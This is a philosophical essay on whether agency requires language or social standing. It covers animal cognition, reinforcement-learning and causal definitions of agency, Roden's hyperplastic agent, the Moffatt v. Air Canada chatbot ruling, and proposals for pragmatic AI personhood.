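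### Inference without assertion

Brandom agrees with Davidson that only language users have beliefs, but Griffin argues that inferentialism gives Brandom no good reason to think so. Brandom claims that the practice of giving and asking for reasons is sufficient to give states and performances their content. Griffin accepts this but denies that the practice is necessary, and says that Brandom sometimes acknowledges the gap between sufficiency and necessity without doing anything to close it.

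If content comes from inference, a creature that makes inferences should have states with content. Griffin cites several studies of animals, including one by the psychologist Josep Call, who hid food in one of two cups and let great apes listen as he shook them. When he shook only the empty cup and it made no sound, some apes chose the other one. They seem to have reasoned that the food must be there. Griffin grants that researchers disagree about how to interpret such results, although they agree that simple stimulus-response links don't account for the evidence.

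Brandom could reply that an ape can respond to the silence without treating it as a reason, since the ape can't offer that reason to anyone or defend it. Griffin answers that experienced human hunters often can't explain what they are doing, because doing something well and justifying it are different skills. He also denies that assertions need sentences. In hide-and-seek, a child who points at her friend's hiding place has told the seeker where to look.

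Griffin even suggests that animals might keep score. The biologist James Gould trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When they returned to the hive and danced, no other bees followed their directions, but many did once the platform was on the far shore. Perhaps the other bees understood the report but didn't believe it, as Ben understood Anna's claim about the bear. Griffin doesn't rely on this reading, and it is probably wrong. *Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations* (Wray et al., 2008) found that bees did act on dances for food on a lake. Even without that result, Gould's bees might have ignored any dance that pointed to water.

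Griffin also objects that Brandom infers what a creature needs in order to have a belief from what we need in order to ascribe one. We need language to report that a dog believes there is a rabbit in the bushes, but it doesn't follow that the dog needs language to believe it. This objection is fair against many of Brandom's arguments but less effective against his view of commitment, because being committed to a claim, like being enlisted, may depend on how others can treat you.

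In *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom attributes practical intentionality to creatures without language. This is the skilful engagement with objects that an animal shows when it perceives something, acts on it, takes account of the result and acts again. The crow's behaviour is directed at the walnut in this sense, and it can succeed or fail. Discursive intentionality, by contrast, involves claims that can serve as reasons for other claims. On this view the crow can try to open the nut, but it can't believe that the nut is still closed in the way that someone who could give this as a reason does.

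Griffin calls Brandom's phrase "discursive intentionality" a "bit of a Trojan horse" because it sounds like the ability to talk about one's beliefs, but Brandom uses it for having beliefs at all. Griffin also suspects that Brandom regards even practical intentionality as derived from interpreters. If practical intentionality isn't derived, Brandom can allow that some agents don't speak, though they don't act on reasons as speakers do. Practical intentionality must also involve more than feedback. Otherwise a thermostat would have it, since a thermostat senses a temperature, switches on a heater and responds to the result.

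### Definitions of agency without language

Some accounts of agency require neither language nor recognition by others. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity, to be a source of its interactions with them, and to regulate those interactions by a norm that comes from its own organisation. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions because it produces its own membrane, propels itself, and will die if it doesn't find food. A dead leaf blown into the sunshine doesn't meet them, because the wind moves it.

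Patrick Butlin bases agency on learning. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), he discusses systems that try out actions, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour to obtain more reward over time. Training often increases a total in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a move that earns 1 point now and nothing afterwards has a total of 1, while a move that earns nothing now but 2 points on the next turn has a total of 1.8. A system that learns to prefer the second move has learned to act for the sake of a later result. Butlin argues that such systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead can, in a sense, act for reasons.

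In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They imagine a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor to reach some cheese. If the cheese were usually on the other side, or the mouse usually slid in the wrong direction, the mouse would learn to move differently. Their diagram of this example has variables both for events, such as where the mouse goes, and for the rules that govern those events. The mouse is an agent because the rule for its movements depends on the rules for where it ends up and where the cheese is.

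The table applies these accounts to some familiar machines. Its judgements do not appear in this form in the original sources, and some would change with the details of the machine.

| Account | Thermostat | Game-playing program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | No. People keep it running and decide what temperature is right. | No. Winning and losing make no difference to whether it continues to exist. | No. A system that had to earn the money for its own computing would come closer. |
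| Learning to pursue goals (Butlin) | No, if it follows a fixed rule. | Yes, if it learned from the results of its own moves. | Plausibly, if its training rewarded the results of its own actions. Learning to predict existing text is not enough. |
| Causal adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Not by itself. | Yes, if it would play differently under different rules. | Often, but this needs testing for each system and task. |

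The thermostat fails the causal test because, if someone rewires the heater so that the "on" signal switches it off, the thermostat goes on sending the same signal while the room gets colder. But if we count the engineers as part of the system, the system does adapt, because they would have designed the thermostat differently for such a heater. The result depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, and people have to make that choice.

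Game-playing programs also vary. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so if stalemate had counted as a win, training would have produced a different style of play. A finished network that chose moves without looking ahead might keep playing the old way after such a change. For a language-model agent, experimenters could make the "delete" command move a file to an archive and let the agent see the result. An agent that wanted to free up space should then look for another command, and one that only repeats the usual sequence of commands fails the test in this case.

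These definitions disagree because they are based on different features of familiar agents. Self-maintenance explains why some results are good or bad for the system itself, but this condition is hard for machines to meet when people keep them running. The other definitions fit machines more easily, though a chess program that learned to win has nothing at stake in winning. Davidson could say that none of this amounts to acting for a reason. He would then need another name for what the program does, because its moves are still directed at a result and it selects different moves when they are needed to reach that result.

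### Roden's hyperplastic agent

Roden wants an account of agency that leaves room for machines very unlike us. In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he describes posthumans as things that originated in the Wide Human, his term for the system of people and their technology, but now act outside it. A discarded phone is no longer useful to anyone, but it isn't posthuman, because it doesn't act. To exclude it, Roden proposes that a minimal agent is a system that maintains itself, and that its functional autonomy grows with its ability to exploit the world to survive. Such an agent needn't speak or answer to anyone's norms.

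His most extreme example is the hyperplastic agent. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, he defines it as an agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its ability to make further changes. If the taste of milk brought back unpleasant memories, a person might need hours of therapy to weaken the association, but a hyperplastic agent could find the connections responsible and alter them directly.

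Roden argues that beliefs and desires would be useless for describing a hyperplastic agent. He assumes Davidson's view that every mental event is a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. When we attribute a belief to someone, we may have to revise the attribution later to make better sense of everything else she says and does, and nothing in physics corresponds to this. So even if the agent knew exactly how it was about to change itself physically, it couldn't infer what it would believe or want afterwards.

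People have the same difficulty in principle, but they manage because their design stays roughly the same. You can assume you will still believe tomorrow that Lima is the capital of Peru unless you come across evidence against it. According to Roden, a hyperplastic agent couldn't assume this, because one of its alterations to itself might remove the belief. It would have to plan those alterations in physical terms. Others couldn't predict it from its beliefs either, so Davidson's method of interpretation would fail, even if some other kind of creature could make sense of it.

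Roden's conclusion doesn't follow from the agent's ability to change itself. A homeowner who can repaint her front door at any time can still tell visitors to look for the green one, because she knows whether she plans to repaint it. A hyperplastic agent would also control its own changes. If it wanted to finish a long project with others, it would have a reason to keep some of its aims fixed, and the others could use those aims to predict its behavior.

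Rough laws can be useful even if there are no strict ones. Steele and colleagues could predict which colour a network would name after they altered its activity, and their method worked regardless of whether the network had beliefs. A complete redesign of the network might make the method useless, but a system that altered itself gradually could find rough laws and replace them as they stopped working. Someone who rejects Davidson's view could go further and say that a hyperplastic agent might calculate its future beliefs from its physical design.

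It is also unclear what makes a hyperplastic an agent. Roden gives it an Agenda, a set of things its alterations are supposed to achieve, but says that the Agenda can't consist of beliefs or desires. He suggests that a hyperplastic might have no fixed boundary or working limits to maintain, so self-maintenance can't explain its agency either. He presents the problem as a dispute between two monsters, Scylla, who thinks there could be agents we can't recognise as such, and Charybdis, who finds it absurd to apply a concept where nobody could tell that it applied. Roden doesn't think siding with Charybdis helps, because nobody has a satisfactory account of who would do the recognising. He ends up treating agency as indeterminate.

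A hyperplastic agent, a machine that rebuilds itself at will, is logically possible, though Roden accepts that anything very close to it may be impossible in a world like ours. An observer could check its agency, up to a point, with the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, by changing the effects of its actions and seeing whether it acted differently. But its aims would have to stay the same during the test, and during that time the observer could describe what it was trying to do. A hyperplastic agent therefore seems coherent if it keeps some of its aims for a while, but then it isn't completely uninterpretable. If it changed all of them at every moment, it would be hard to say that it was doing anything.

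The crow or Arthur would be enough to show that an agent doesn't need language or a community, so Roden's example needn't be so exotic.

### Being held responsible

Some actions depend on social standing. A ten-year-old can mark a ballot paper but can't vote, and nobody can resign from a job they don't have. Brandom thinks making a claim is also an action of this sort. One might go further and say all agency depends on social standing.

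In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that saying "He did it" primarily assigns responsibility, much as a judge's ruling does, rather than describing what happened. The claim can be withdrawn if it turns out that someone pushed him. If Hart was right, we can't first discover that a thing is an agent and then decide whether to hold it responsible, because calling its movement an action already holds it responsible.

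The philosopher Peter Geach objected that people can say "he did it" without holding anyone responsible. Someone who says "If he broke the window, he will have to pay" hasn't accused him. But that sentence and the statement "He broke the window" together imply that he will have to pay, so "he broke the window" must mean the same in both. Hart later abandoned the view Geach criticized.

A more plausible version of the claim applies only to persons. Roden discusses Daryl Wennemann's *Posthuman Personhood* (2013), which follows Kant in treating a true agent as a person who can reflect on herself as a member of a community and answer to its reasons. People may acquire this ability partly through being held responsible, as when parents ask a small child to explain why she hit her brother. The child learns to consider reasons because someone expects her to have them. In that case, social treatment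 helps produce this kind of agent. But parents presumably treat a child this way, and not a washing machine, because they think the child can learn from it.

Social standing usually seems to follow abilities that are already there, and people can wrongly grant or deny it. Slave codes in the American South denied enslaved people most legal rights, but courts still punished them for crimes. Lacking standing didn't stop them from acting for reasons. In 1386, a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow executed for killing a child, but the trial didn't give the sow any understanding of what it had done.

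Even if agency depends on how people ought to treat someone, rather than on how they actually treat her, we still need to know why they ought to treat her as responsible. The natural answer is that she can understand what she is doing and change it in response to reasons. These facts about her may involve other people, since she learned from them to give reasons, but a court or a community doesn't create them by a verdict.

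### An airline and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But under its policy the airline didn't accept applications after the trip, and it refused him the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

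Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for what appeared there. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

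The decision shows that a court can decide who must answer for a statement without deciding whether the machine that produced it understood anything. The result would be the same whether or not the chatbot was itself committed to the statement. But the decision doesn't show that the chatbot wasn't an agent in the philosopher's sense. The airline could also have been liable if an employee at the ticket desk had given Moffatt the same false information, and the employee would certainly have been an agent.

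If an AI system went on making contracts after the company that launched it had dissolved, it might be harder to find someone to hold responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) propose treating personhood as a bundle of obligations, covering both rights and responsibilities, that societies confer for practical reasons, rather than as a property to be discovered in a system. The bundle can be divided. For example, a law might let an AI system make contracts and require it to keep a deposit to compensate anyone it harmed, without giving it a vote or a right not to be switched off. On their view, legislators needn't first settle whether the system is conscious or rational.

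Admiralty law already lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship itself, and a court can have the ship seized and sold. This is useful when the owner is abroad or hard to identify, and nobody has to suppose that the ship did anything wrong. Giving an AI system a deposit could likewise help its customers even if the system did not know it could lose the money.

Fenoglio held that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction you. The ship occupies part of this position without undertaking anything. A court can sell it to pay a debt, but the ship can't dispute the debt or promise to do better. An AI system that answered a customer's complaint, corrected its records and took more care with its next contract would be a much better candidate for undertaking commitments. The law could give the system a position it now lacks, but the system would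 need those abilities to use it.

The pragmatic view seems right about liability, where the aim is to compensate people and prevent harm. It is less satisfactory as an account of everything we owe to others. If societies could confer or withhold rights as it suited them, enslaved people would have had no grounds to object to laws that denied them rights. Leibo and colleagues can reply that some reasons for conferring rights are better than others. But some of the best reasons would be facts about the person or system, such as whether it can suffer.

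### Agents, interpreters and bearers of rights

An agent acts to bring something about, an interpreter attributes beliefs or commitments to others, and a bearer of rights is owed something. Ordinary adults are all of these, so it is easy to assume that they go together. Other cases come apart:

| Case | Agent? | Interpreter? | Bearer of legal rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn baby | Only in a minimal sense | No | Yes |
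| A crow | Yes, on accounts that don't require language | Uncertain | Usually only the protection of wildlife laws |
| The Whanganui River in New Zealand | No | No | Yes, since 2017, with human guardians to act for it |
| A chess program that learned by playing | On Butlin's account | No | No |
| A current language-model agent | Depends on the account and the system | Disputed | No |

An AI system that books flights may therefore be an agent without understanding what its customer believes. A law that let it own money wouldn't make it better at discovering those beliefs, and its success at booking flights wouldn't show that switching it off would wrong it.

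An interpreter that isn't an agent is harder to imagine. Suppose a language model only answers questions about what the characters in a story believe. Dennett could count it as an interpreter if treating it as one was the best way to predict its answers. Brandom would ask whether it ever acts on the beliefs it attributes, such as by refusing to rely on a character who has lied. If it only supplies answers that people act on, then on his account those people are the interpreters.
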